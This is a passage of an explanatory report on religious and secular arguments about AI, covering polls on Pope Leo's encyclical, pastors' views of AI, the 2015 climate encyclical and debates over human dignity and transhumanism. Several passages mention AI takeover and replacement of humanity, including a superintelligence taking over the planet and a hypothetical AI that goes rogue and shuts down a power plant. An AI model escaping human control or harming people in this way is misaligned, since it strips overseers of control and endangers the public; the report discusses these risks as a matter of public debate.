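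The quotations also differ in strength and length. Hardly anyone opposes moral judgement, while Hawley made several sweeping claims at once, and people who accepted only some of them had no good way to answer. Andreessen's quotation is about twice as long as Leo's. It came last even though it also appeals to morality, including a duty to our children, so moral language alone evidently wasn't enough.

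For both Altman and Sacks, 44% of people neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 18% disagreed with Altman and 21% with Sacks.

The survey results are broken down by party, state and education, but not by religion, so they don't show whether churchgoers liked the pope's words more than other people did. The institute has also publicly opposed federal pre-emption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws. Toscano and Stone tried to word their questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But the institute chose the quotations, and pairing a mild line from the pope with a grand one from Andreessen could produce this ranking even if the questions were neutral.

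YouGov (2026) ran a similar test on 1,604 Americans a few days after Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*. It adapted two statements from the pope. Of the respondents, 83% agreed that AI feels no joy or pain and does not know from within what love or friendship mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love. A similar share, 65%, agreed with a line from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. A quotation from Altman got 54% agreement, 16 points more than a different Altman quotation got in the other poll.

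People who liked Pope Leo and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates, without knowing that the statements were his. This suggests that his ideas about AI are less divisive than he is, but not that he can win over his critics. Press coverage blurred this distinction. Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, wrote that respondents "agreed with Pope Leo". The article also quoted the encyclical's longer original sentence instead of the shortened version respondents had read.

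The fifth statement, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. Only 22% agreed, while 50% disagreed and 28% weren't sure. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of extinction should disagree with a statement that allows no exceptions, so YouGov went too far in concluding that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Most people in Quinnipiac's September poll worried that AI could threaten human survival. A speaker of any faith will probably keep more of the audience by describing a serious risk than by announcing certain death.

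### What believers think of Pope Leo

Citing Pope Leo is likely to help a message in some churches and hurt it in others. The figures below come from PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250*, a survey of more than 5,000 adults that ended a week before the encyclical appeared on 25 May 2026.

| Group | Favourable view of Leo | Favourable view of Trump |
|---|---|---|
| White Catholic | 75% | 46% |
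| Jewish | 66% | 31% |
| Hispanic Catholic | 64% | 23% |
| White mainline Protestant | 61% | 48% |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 54% | 21% |
| Black Protestant | 52% | 13% |
| Latter-day Saint | 47% | 44% |
| White evangelical Protestant | 41% | 67% |
| Hispanic Protestant | 35% | 37% |
| All adults | 56% | 34% |

Among Republicans, 47% had a favourable view of Leo, compared with 73% of Democrats. Some people have no opinion of him, so a figure below half doesn't mean that most of a group dislikes him. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* reports that 27% of all adults had an unfavourable view of him and another 15% had never heard of him.

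Four in ten white evangelicals like Pope Leo, which is notable because he has no authority in their churches. Still, anyone quoting him to them is addressing a group in which more people admire Donald Trump. Whether people like Leo is also only a rough guide to whether he can persuade them. An evangelical may think Leo is a decent man but see no reason to take his advice on technology, or may disagree with him about the papacy but think he is right about AI. None of these polls measured how much people trust him on AI.

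#### The conflict with President Trump

Leo's political standing changed within a year of his election. In June 2025, similar shares of Democrats (48%) and Republicans (42%) viewed him favourably, according to AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025). Nearly half of the public didn't yet know enough about him to have an opinion. In April 2026, he spoke out against the war in Iran, and Trump called him weak on crime and terrible for foreign policy.

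In a YouGov (2026) poll of Americans that month, more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each of three remarks Leo had made about peace. But when asked whose side they took on the war, 66% chose Trump and Vice President JD Vance, and 10% chose Leo. People can evidently agree with much of what a speaker says and still side against him when the question is about loyalty.

Even Catholics were divided over the war, though less sharply, with 42% agreeing more with Leo and 31% with Trump and Vance. Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement viewed Leo unfavourably by a margin of 27 points, while other Republicans viewed him favourably by 14.

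The clearest sign of damage is among Catholic Republicans. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) compares Pew surveys from August 2025 and the week after the encyclical. Among Catholics who identified as Republican or leaned that way, Leo's favourable rating fell from 84% to 72% and his unfavourable rating rose from 6% to 22%. His favourable rating among Catholic Democrats fell from 89% to 84%.

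The 12-point drop is too large to be due to chance, but the quarrel may not explain all of it. Leo also criticised the treatment of migrants in the United States, and Catholic Republicans had viewed Pope Francis less favourably than Catholic Democrats did in his later years.

Catholic Republicans are divided over the dispute between Pope Leo and Trump. In the Pew survey, 28% thought only Leo had been too critical of the other man, 21% thought only Trump had, and 11% thought both had. The other 40% blamed neither man or didn't answer. A speaker at a mostly Republican parish therefore shouldn't assume that the congregation sides with either man. The pope also remains most popular with the Catholics most likely to hear a homily, since 85% of those who attend Mass weekly view him favourably, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never go.

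Scanlon (2026), in *Pew*, reported that Trump's approval among Catholics had fallen from 47% at the start of his second term to 30% in October 2026. Collins (2026), in *Catholic support for Trump is declining*, cautioned that a similar decline in Catholic support for Republicans might be part of a national trend, so the fall in Trump's approval may not be due to the pope.

### Did the encyclical change anyone's mind?

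The encyclical reached people who don't usually read papal documents. Fortune (2026) described jokes about it spreading online, including one from a self-described atheist who joked that his unbelief was leaving his body. A meme account with more than 3 million followers posted about Leo's call to "disarm" AI with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". The caption was meant as praise, but a conservative Catholic who saw it might well have concluded that the encyclical was meant for liberals.

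Some politicians paid attention too. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* quotes Anthony Granado, an official of the US bishops' conference, who said everyone he talked to was excited about Leo. Granado is not a neutral judge, and lawmakers may be excited about a popular pope without changing how they vote.

Polls from before and after publication show no sign that the public became more worried. On 9–11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. Just after the encyclical, 65% said so when asked a similar question. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which gives a margin of roughly 5 points for the difference between them (√(3.5² + 3.5²)). The 6-point drop is only just outside that margin, and the change in wording could easily explain it. Leo's popularity barely changed, from 55% favourable and 24%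 unfavourable in April to 55% and 23% afterwards (YouGov, 2026).

These comparisons could miss a real effect. Few people could have read a long papal letter within a week, and priests had barely had time to preach on it. Each poll also surveyed different people, and the published results don't show whether Catholics' views of AI changed. If the encyclical had shifted Catholics' views by 5 points and nobody else's, the national figure would have risen by only about 1 point, because Catholics are roughly a fifth of American adults.

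### Lessons from the 2015 climate encyclical

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compared Leo's effort on AI with Pope Francis's on climate change. Francis published *Laudato Si'* in June 2015 and visited the United States that September. Researchers have so far studied the results in more depth than those of Leo's encyclical, and have reached different conclusions.

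*The Francis Effect* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reported the most optimistic findings on the pope's influence. It surveyed Americans in the spring of 2015 and again that autumn, after the pope's visit. By then, 17% of Americans and 35% of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their own views of global warming, and concern had risen, especially among Catholics.

In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,755 people, including more than 700 Catholics, some just before the encyclical and the rest soon after it. People who knew about the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change overall, but liberals and conservatives who had heard of it were further apart on the issue than those who had not. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also rated the pope as less credible on the subject.

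Conservative Catholics in 2015 faced what political scientists call cross-pressure. The pope called climate change an urgent moral problem, while many Republican politicians and commentators doubted that it was a problem. Catholics who respected both could reduce the conflict by changing their view of climate change, by trusting their party less, or by deciding that the pope should stick to religion. The last is the easiest because it lets them stay loyal to both their church and their party.

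In *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*, Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2017) showed a randomly chosen part of their sample a picture of Francis before asking about climate change. Those people were more likely than the rest to regard it as a moral issue. Both Republicans and Democrats responded this way.

Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. *The Francis Effect* relied partly on people's own reports of what influenced them, and someone who admires the pope may credit him for a view they already held. The coming UN climate conference in Paris may also have contributed to the rise in concern. Li and colleagues compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who hadn't. Those who follow the news closely tend to be more partisan, so the encyclical may not have caused the wider gap. The picture experiment avoids both problems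 because it assigned people at random to see Francis or not. But it measured responses within minutes, and the question was whether the issue was moral, which a person can accept while doubting that it is serious.

All three could be right. A reminder of the pope may briefly make people see an issue in moral terms, and months of argument in the news may then push them back towards their parties. Pew's 2015 polls fit this account, as Francis's admirers warmed to him while some other Catholics turned away. Between June and October, the share of Catholics with a favourable view of him fell from 86% to 81%, but the share with a *very* favourable view rose from 52% to 62%.

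Leo begins with less goodwill among Catholic Republicans than Francis had. PRRI's survey found that 67% of them viewed Leo favourably, compared with 90% for Francis in 2015. If some of them discounted Francis when he was that popular, they will find it easier to discount Leo. But Leo's subject, AI, is less partisan than climate change. In the poll after *Magnifica Humanitas*, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. A Catholic Republican who agrees with Leo about AI also agrees with most other Republicans, so there is little conflict between following the pope and siding with their party.

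### Politicians and the risk of a party split

Catholic Republicans now face little conflict between the pope and their party on AI, but this might not last, because Republican leaders are further from the pope on the issue than Republican voters are. Trump signed an executive order asking for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI companies, while Pope Leo wants stronger regulation. If Republican voters start to see lighter regulation as their party's position, Catholics among them will face the same pressure as in 2015.

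An experiment in Toscano and Stone's survey offers evidence on whether this has happened. They told each respondent about one imaginary congressional candidate, randomly varying the candidate's party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump voters and supporters of Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, favoured candidates of their own party who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican candidates who supported federal pre-emption lost support even among Republican-leaning voters. Republicans in Democratic-leaning states were more favourable to pre-emption.

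Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting their own votes, but random assignment makes the comparison between positions more reliable than the estimated size of any shift. The experiment suggests that a conservative politician can advocate limits on AI without losing conservative voters. It didn't test a warning about catastrophe. The survey's closest question was about an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, and 69% wanted major fines or penalties for the company responsible.

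A politician can also make a religious messenger more acceptable. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Vance, a Catholic, called the US government "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and said that the Church was. Someone introducing Leo's argument to a Republican audience could begin with that remark. But Vance made it before the quarrel over Iran, and a listener may ask whether he still thinks so.

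### Pastors as messengers

A Baptist who distrusts popes and politicians may still listen to their own pastor. Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 10% of 1,003 senior Protestant pastors surveyed by telephone in September 2025 regularly used AI for ministry and 32% were experimenting with it. Another 18% were waiting to see better examples, 18% were deliberately avoiding it and 20% were ignoring it.

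Pastors' attitudes to AI differed widely by denomination. Lutherans and Baptists were the most resistant, with 46% and 42% avoiding or ignoring it, compared with only 16% in Holiness churches, which grew out of Methodism. In Holiness churches, 61% of pastors used AI or were experimenting with it, compared with 35% of Baptist pastors. Pastors of large churches were also more likely to use it, with 58% using or experimenting with AI where at least 250 people attended worship. Because large churches have far more people than small ones, the share of churchgoers whose pastor uses AI is probably higher than the share of pastors who use it, which is 42%.

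Other surveys found much higher use. According to FaithTalk 970's *AI Is Becoming More Popular Among Pastors*, Barna found that only 13% of Protestant pastors never use AI. Half used it for brainstorming, and about a third for graphics or administration. A pastor who makes a poster with AI might tell Barna he uses AI but tell Lifeway he doesn't use it for ministry. Use may also have grown between the surveys.

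Lifeway Research offered pastors six possible concerns about AI in ministry, and a majority chose each one:

- AI-generated content has to be checked for errors (84%).
- It is hard to make sure that AI relies only on trustworthy sources (81%).
- Its programming may be biased (76%).
- Users don't disclose that AI helped them (62%).
- AI content drawn from other people's work is plagiarism (59%).
- God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person (55%).

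The objection closest to the argument from human uniqueness came last. It was more common among evangelical pastors than mainline ones (58% vs. 51%), and most common among Baptists (66%). Mainline pastors were more worried about plagiarism (65% vs. 56%). These are all reasons to be careful with a tool. The list didn't include loss of control, so the survey can't show how many pastors would be willing to warn a congregation about it.

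Only 6% of Black pastors were ignoring AI, compared with 20% of white pastors. Fewer Black pastors worried about unreliable sources (67% against 82%) or undisclosed use (49% against 63%). They may be better placed than most to talk about AI from experience, and their audiences may be more willing to listen.

#### Do congregations want to hear about AI?

In a Lifeway Research survey, Protestant churchgoers were evenly split on whether they would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, with 42% saying they would, 43% saying they would not, and 15% unsure. Half of those under 30 and 53% of those aged 30 to 49 would value one, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over. Men were more likely than women to value one (51% against 34%), and African Americans were more likely than white churchgoers (51% against 39%).

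Worry about AI does not seem to drive interest in sermons about it. Churchgoers with some college education were more concerned about AI's influence on Christianity than those with a bachelor's degree, but much less interested in hearing a sermon on AI (38% of those with some college, against 51% of those with a bachelor's). Graduates are more likely to use AI at work and may want practical help with decisions they already face. A sermon that opens with everyday uses of AI, such as a student's essay or an employee's report, could hold their attention better than one that opens with the end of the world, though the preacher would then have to move clearly from everyday use to catastrophic risk.

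Pastors might also prefer to explain the arguments without taking a side. Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology* reports that when a Bible passage is disputed, 60% of pastors want AI to explain all the main interpretations without choosing one. A pastor who wants this from AI could treat experts' disagreement about AI risk the same way, and would face less criticism if one side turned out to be wrong.

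Nobody appears to have tested whether a sermon changes what people think about AI, but sermons can affect what people do, according to an experiment in Nairobi, Kenya. *Religion as a Stimulant of Political Participation* (McClendon and Riedl, 2015) randomly assigned people to listen to different messages like those in real sermons. Messages like those common in Pentecostal churches, which stress each listener's power to change their own life, made people more likely to join a political text-message campaign.

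That setting is very different from American churchgoers hearing about AI, but the result suggests that a congregation may need to hear that its members can do something about a problem, as well as how serious it is. For example, a pastor could end a sermon on AI by naming the local member of Congress and a bill to ask about.

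## Can believers and non-believers share the idea of human dignity?

A bill on AI needs support from many people who will never hear a sermon about it. Of the religious ideas that speakers use to argue for caution, human dignity seems the most likely to reach them, because it also appears in constitutions and human rights treaties. But people who agree on the phrase may disagree about what it means, and those disagreements emerge as soon as someone asks why people have dignity.

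### Where dignity comes from

In ancient Rome, some people had more dignity than others. Adam Schulman explains in *Bioethics and the Question of Human Dignity* that the Latin word meant roughly worthiness for honour and esteem. We still use "dignity" this way when we admire someone's courage or composure. Schulman's essay introduces the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), a collection by members of the council, which advised George W. Bush, and by writers it invited.

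In human rights treaties, everyone has equal dignity. Religious accounts usually explain this dignity as a gift. If God made people in his image, they don't earn their worth and can't lose it. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), written by Catholic theologians, applies the same idea to personal identity, which it describes as a gift and a task that starts from the body a person has been given. But Schulman points out that the belief that people are made in God's image can also support ambitious technology, even cloning, if it means people are co-creators who should finish God's work.

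The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant based dignity on reason. He thought that people can freely obey a moral law they give themselves, and that this makes it wrong to use anyone merely as a means. An atheist can accept this view. According to *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates*, Kant held that a person's dignity can't be lost or reduced. Schulman doubts that the theory protects infants or people with dementia, who can't reason in this way. It also gives little guidance on mood-altering drugs or the sale of organs, as long as the person consents. A machine that really could govern itself by a moral law would also seem to qualify for dignity, which is a further difficulty for the theory.

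The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) refers to the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, and at least 37 national constitutions adopted since 1945 mention dignity. Schulman notes that these documents never define the term, and he calls it a placeholder for whatever it is about human beings that entitles them to rights. Leaving it undefined made sense after the Second World War, when preventing another Holocaust was more urgent than settling a philosophical argument.

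### Agreeing without saying why

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain thought that people could agree on rights while disagreeing about their basis. V. Bradley Lewis recounts that when someone asked Maritain how supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had reached agreement, he replied that they could agree "provided no one asks us why". For example, a Catholic may oppose torture because the victim bears God's image, and a Kantian because the torturer is using the victim as a mere means, but both can support outlawing it.

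It is less clear how many people shared this agreement. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, surveyed thinkers about human rights and published many of their answers in a 1949 volume introduced by Maritain. According to UNESCO, the project's coordinator, Jacques Havet, wrote that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches". Havet was praising his own project, and replies from intellectuals can't show what most of humanity believed. *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* describes how its author asked for the evidence behind a modern claim about the survey and found that it came from that one volume.

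The American philosopher John Rawls developed a stricter version of the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. He described an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with different religions and philosophies support the same basic political principles, each for their own moral reasons. This is more stable than a truce, which people may break when they become strong enough to win. For example, a Christian who believes that God forbids slavery won't bring it back when Christians gain a majority. Rawls meant the consensus to cover basic rights and institutions, not a complete account of what makes a life good.

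Rawls also came to accept religious arguments in politics, as long as the people making them eventually offered reasons that citizens of any faith or none could accept. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who is not religious, expects more of secular citizens. He turns to religious traditions because he thinks they still inspire a sense of belonging and mutual obligation, according to *From Jürgen Habermas to George Lindbeck*. He therefore welcomes religious language in public debate, but wants people to translate it into secular terms before it enters the law.

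Habermas admits that translating religious ideas into secular language can leave out part of their meaning. In a 2001 speech quoted in *Habermas and Ratzinger on the future of religion*, he said that "something was lost" when people began to speak of guilt instead of sin. For example, a believer who has wronged someone now dead can still ask God for forgiveness, but a person who feels only guilt has nobody left to ask.

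Maritain's approach of leaving the reasons for dignity undiscussed works best for abuses everyone already recognises, such as torture, and works badly for new technologies. Two people who agree that dignity rules out torture may disagree about whether it rules out editing an embryo's genes to raise its intelligence, and they can hardly make progress without discussing why people have dignity. Schulman thought that growing power over human nature would force societies to have this discussion.

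### The argument against transhumanism

Critics of transhumanism usually answer by connecting dignity with human nature. They don't all make the same argument, but a combined version has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Every human being has equal worth, whatever their abilities.
2. A good human life depends partly on limits that we didn't choose, such as having a body, needing other people and dying.
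3. Transhumanists treat human beings, with these limits, as something to surpass.
4. A society that thinks this way will come to see the lives of less able people as less worthy.
5. People who redesign human beings take power over others who can't consent.
6. Therefore, people should not use technology to surpass human nature.

Most secular critics can accept the first premise, though for different reasons. The fourth is central to Pope Leo's argument in paragraphs 115 to 120 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. If the goal is an improved human, ordinary people begin to seem unfinished, and people with severe disabilities begin to seem like failures. Non-believers can find this plausible too, but it is a prediction about how attitudes will change, so it needs evidence. A society could also develop better treatments while becoming kinder to disabled people.

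The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has a secular version of the same fear. He calls the essential human quality that entitles everyone to equal respect "Factor X", and he doesn't identify it with any single ability. He worries that if we alter human nature without knowing what this quality consists of, we may destroy the basis for treating people as equals. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), classes Fukuyama's objections to enhancement as secular, so this kind of opposition isn't limited to believers.

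The second premise is much harder to share. Leon Kass (2008), in *Defending Human Dignity*, argues that we can't tell whether a change to human beings is an improvement unless we know what is admirable about being human. Kass, the first head of the President's Council, thinks that much of what is admirable comes from our struggle with need and mortality, as a dancer depends on gravity. He worries that a drug for happiness would give people pleasant feelings without the love and achievement that ought to produce them.

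Leo makes a similar point in paragraph 120, where he says that someone who gave up the adventure of human life in order to overcome every limit would no longer be human. But his alternative is religious. Cardinal Fernandez (2026) explains that the encyclical does not deny people's desire to go beyond themselves, and that the true way to do so is through grace, meaning God's help. So Leo and a secular critic could both reject a plan to defeat death, even though only Leo expects eternal life.

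A secular critic can agree with Kass about the drug and still see nothing good in dying at 40. The premise is also a view about what makes a life good, and Rawls wanted to leave such views out of the shared basis for a country's laws. A speaker who relies on it will lose the support of many otherwise sympathetic secular people.

Habermas offers the fifth premise as a non-religious argument. He feared that someone who learned that another person had chosen their genes might no longer feel like the author of their own life or the equal of the person who chose. He made an exception for treatment, because we can reasonably presume that a future child would consent to avoiding a terrible disease. Schulman cites an older version from the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who argued that power over nature turns out to be power that some people have over others.

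*Knowing There Is No God, Still We Should Not Play God?* (2006) finds that Habermas's conclusions about genetic enhancement resemble those of many Christian theologians, but that his general philosophy doesn't justify the distinctions he needs. His argument also doesn't apply to an adult who takes a drug to improve her own memory.

Transhumanists' own writings show that the third premise is true of some of them and false of others. A secular critic who accepts everything except the second premise would conclude only that people shouldn't use technology in ways that demean the less able or dominate those who can't consent. The critic would see nothing wrong with surpassing human limits as such.

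### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

In a 2003 editorial, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that medical ethics should drop the word "dignity" because it is either a slogan or a vague name for something we can describe better. In her view, people who ask to "die with dignity", for instance, want doctors to respect their decisions about life support. "Respect for persons" could replace "dignity" with no loss of meaning, she argued, if we spell out what it requires (informed consent, confidentiality, no discrimination or abuse). According to *Human Dignity and Respect for Persons* (Davis, 2008), the Council's 2008 volume was partly a response to her.

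One reply is that someone can make a free choice that still seems to violate their dignity. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that if respecting people meant only respecting their autonomy, voluntary slavery would not be wrong in itself. The paper considers adding basic rights to autonomy, which would satisfy most liberals, but warns that a sceptic could just as easily use Macklin's method to replace rights with other terms.

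Another reply is that some people can't make decisions for others to respect. *Dignity as recognition respect* extends dignity to people who can't act or reason, and discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three British infants at the centre of court cases over life support. Macklin can answer that "respect for persons" also covers infants, but she would then have to explain why a baby who can't reason counts as a person. Schulman also complains that she never says why persons deserve respect.

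The philosopher Linda Barclay gives a more ordinary example, reported by BioEdge, in which hospital staff follow a patient's decisions but still treat the patient with contempt. This is a good reason to keep the word "dignity", although Macklin might say that contempt is already a failure of respect for persons.

Macklin's test is useful for writing speeches about AI. If a sentence means the same with "consent" or "fair treatment" in place of "dignity", the plainer word is better. A complaint that a company trained its AI on people's medical records without asking doesn't need a theory of human nature. The claim that nobody may risk everyone's life without their permission doesn't need one either, and that claim is much of the case against building AI that people can't control.

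### Is the idea too vague to be safe?

One of Schulman's examples shows that the idea of dignity can be vague enough to support conflicting conclusions. An elderly man with early Alzheimer's disease wants to stop taking his heart medicine so that he will die before the dementia gets worse. One person might say that this spares him an undignified end, another that it violates the equal dignity of every life, and a third that dignity means letting him decide.

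The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, used confusion like this to attack the Council's 2008 volume. Some of its contributors write that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity, he complained, while others write that nothing can take it away. He made three further objections:

- Dignity is relative. Kass considers it shameful to lick an ice cream in public, and Pinker doesn't.
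- People readily trade it for other things. Anyone who has had a colonoscopy has put health before dignity.
- It can do harm. Dictators demand respect for their own dignity, and governments have used the dignity of a religion as a reason to punish its critics.

The first two objections depend on the Roman meaning of "dignity". A patient in an open-backed hospital gown has lost some composure but none of the worth that makes it wrong to experiment on him without consent. Kass's distinction between basic and full dignity also resolves the apparent contradiction about slavery. Everyone has basic dignity by being human, while full dignity depends on living well. Slavery violates basic dignity without destroying it, and makes full dignity much harder to achieve.

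Kass's distinction also has problems. He admits that when we ask what makes human beings special, we end up listing abilities such as thought and moral choice, which some people have lost or never had. He tries to solve this by arguing that our higher abilities depend on the living body, so respecting them requires respecting human life as a whole. This explains why we should protect the body of someone who can think, but it is less convincing when applied to someone who will never be able to.

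Pinker's preferred alternative, autonomy, has critics too. In First Things' *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, Paul Griffiths accused him of being allergic to Jews and Christians who bring their faith into policy debates. Griffiths's better argument, as Commonweal reports, was that autonomy is no more straightforward than dignity. If a gambler asks a casino to turn him away and then begs to be let in, respect for his autonomy doesn't settle which request the casino should follow.

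Pinker's strongest objection is that appeals to dignity can be abused. A vague principle lets officials ban whatever disgusts them, and a better definition won't stop an official who ignores it. Pinker grants that humiliation matters, because onlookers find it easier to mistreat people who have been degraded. But he thinks laws based on such harm to others need evidence that it occurs. A speaker who wants to restrict AI in the name of dignity should likewise name the harm and give evidence of it.

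Pinker also found that, excluding two members of the Council's staff, 15 of the 21 contributors were either strong advocates of religion in public life (four) or worked for Christian institutions (another eleven). This makes the volume weak evidence that secular thinkers accept the Council's idea of dignity, although Bostrom and the atheist philosopher Daniel Dennett both contributed. As Pinker acknowledged, it doesn't make the contributors' arguments wrong.

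### Could posthumans have dignity?

Bostrom defends both transhumanism and dignity. He separates dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, the Roman sense. He argues that "posthumans", people with abilities far beyond ours, could have both, and could be kinder and wiser than we are. In his view, giving them moral status wouldn't reduce ours, just as giving women equal rights didn't reduce men's worth.

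Bostrom thinks his opponents have misread Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which they often cite. Its people are shallow and obedient because their rulers deliberately stunted them, so he sees them as less than human rather than more. He adds that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, with our cities, telephones and long lives, yet we haven't lost our dignity. He answers Habermas by pointing out that a child whose genes come from chance didn't choose them either. He also says people were entirely wrong to predict that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer psychologically when they found out.

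Charles Rubin replies to Bostrom in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. Kolnai saw dignity in how people come to terms with things they did not choose. Posthumans who could change anything about themselves or their world would have nothing to come to terms with. Bostrom expects them to restrain themselves, but Rubin asks why they would. A king who shows mercy may fear God or know that his luck could turn, but beings with unlimited power would have no such reasons.

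This reply applies to only one of Bostrom's two meanings. Even if Rubin is right that posthumans would lack Kolnai's kind of dignity, it would still be wrong to torture them. His question about restraint is more troubling, because it concerns what they might do to us. Bostrom notes that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10%, and that laws and institutions help to prevent this. But the tallest people need everyone else's cooperation, which a group of beings able to run the world without us might not need.

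Bostrom, a leading defender of transhumanism, recognises this limit himself. He treats creating anything powerful enough to take over the planet as a special case, and says its maker would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations. He also says the programmer of a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative. On this point, he is close to the critics who want a ban until the work is safe.

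### Treatment, enhancement and replacement

The word "transhumanism" makes this agreement hard to see. In another essay, Bostrom lists the end of disease, greater mental abilities and superintelligent machines among the movement's themes. A person could easily want the first, have doubts about the second and dread the third.

| Aim | Religious critics | Secular critics | Transhumanists |
|---|---|---|---|
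| Treating disease | Mostly in favour | In favour | In favour |
| Enhancing healthy people | Mostly opposed | Divided | In favour, if people can choose |
| Replacing humanity with machines | Opposed | Opposed | Divided |

Religious and secular critics rarely object to treating disease unless they object to the method, such as destroying embryos. Habermas accepts genetic treatment, and even Kass objects mainly to uses of technology that go beyond healing. A sermon against "transhumanism" that doesn't mention this may sound like an attack on listeners with cochlear implants.

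The alliance between believers and non-believers is weakest on enhancement, where the second premise matters most. The boundary between treatment and enhancement is also unclear. A drug that dulls painful memories might be treatment for a soldier with severe trauma and enhancement for someone who wants to forget an embarrassing party. People who agree that dignity is important can disagree about both cases.

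Some transhumanists have openly hoped that machines will replace us. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken over. He believed that a person is a pattern of activity in the head and body and "the rest is jelly", so a copy of that pattern in a machine would be the same person. The essay argues that such a being would have different senses, memories and desires, and might have less in common with us than we have with our lemur-like ancestors. We would then have no good reason to think that its world was better than ours, or that it would care about us.

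Replacing humanity would be irreversible, and ignorance is a strong reason not to take an irreversible step, even though it doesn't prove that a world of machines would be worse. A secular critic can accept this argument without any theory of human nature.

Other arguments reach the same conclusion. A Christian can say that God entrusted the earth to humans, and a Kantian can say that nobody may dispose of billions of people as a means to a more intelligent universe. A libertarian can cite The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, which warns that individual liberty would become meaningless if machines that knew better ran everything. Its reasoning is questionable because it assumes that liberty depends on humans being the only rational creatures. But a libertarian could value liberty simply because people want to run their own lives, and would still oppose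 handing those lives over to machines.

Opposition is widest when the replacement is forced on people. If everyone freely chose to copy their minds into computers and let their bodies die, an argument from autonomy would give no reason to object, but Leo and Kass would still object. Bostrom's opposition is also conditional, because he would let a superintelligence go ahead if its makers had a strong enough case. These differences could eventually split an alliance, but its members can still oppose a system that nobody yet knows how to control.

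AI could replace humans without anyone wanting it to, so a speaker who blames transhumanist ideas may wrongly persuade listeners that AI is safe in the hands of people who don't hold those ideas. It is more accurate to oppose the replacement itself, whatever AI's makers believe.

### Translating the image of God

A speaker who wants to oppose replacement before a mixed audience might begin with a sentence like this invented one:

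> God made every person in his image, so nobody has the right to build machines to take our place.

Kass shows one way to put the religious idea of human dignity in secular terms. Genesis 9:6 bans murder because humans are made in the image of God, and Kass reads this as an insight that doesn't depend on the Bible's authority. Human beings speak, plan, create, contemplate and judge, and "even atheists" can see that this sets us apart from other animals. Applied to AI, his method would give the argument that only human beings can reason and judge, so nobody has the right to build machines to take our place. This argument keeps the idea that people are special but bases it on abilities, so it leaves out newborn babies and becomes weaker each time AI improves.

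A better translation would mention no abilities. "Every person has a worth that nobody gave them" comes close, but a Christian would have to reject it, since Christians believe that God gave it. Replacing "nobody" with "no human" solves the problem:

> Every person has a worth that no human gave them and no human can take away. Nobody has the right to replace people with something that works better.

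This version keeps the equality of all people and the limit on what the powerful may do to them. It also keeps some of what Habermas valued in the religious idea, namely that no human being stands over another as a creator.

In the religious version, destroying people wrongs God, whose image they bear. The secular translation can't rely on that reason, so it needs the line about spare parts to make explicit that a person's worth doesn't depend on performance. The translation also leaves open whether machines could have worth of their own, while many believers would take the original to mean that they couldn't.

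The biggest loss in the second version is an explanation of where this worth comes from. An atheist won't find one there, and a believer may find the wording thin without God's love or judgement. Kantians and Christians will have to supply their own reasons, as Maritain expected. But a pastor could use the first version in church and the second in a letter to Congress without being insincere, because anyone who believes the first already has a reason to believe the second.

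## Where religious and secular critics of transhumanism have worked together

Believers and non-believers have campaigned together against human cloning and, more recently, against superintelligence. They have agreed on statements fairly easily, but the cloning campaign found it much harder to get a law passed and stalled over a disagreement about embryos.

### How far the publics overlap

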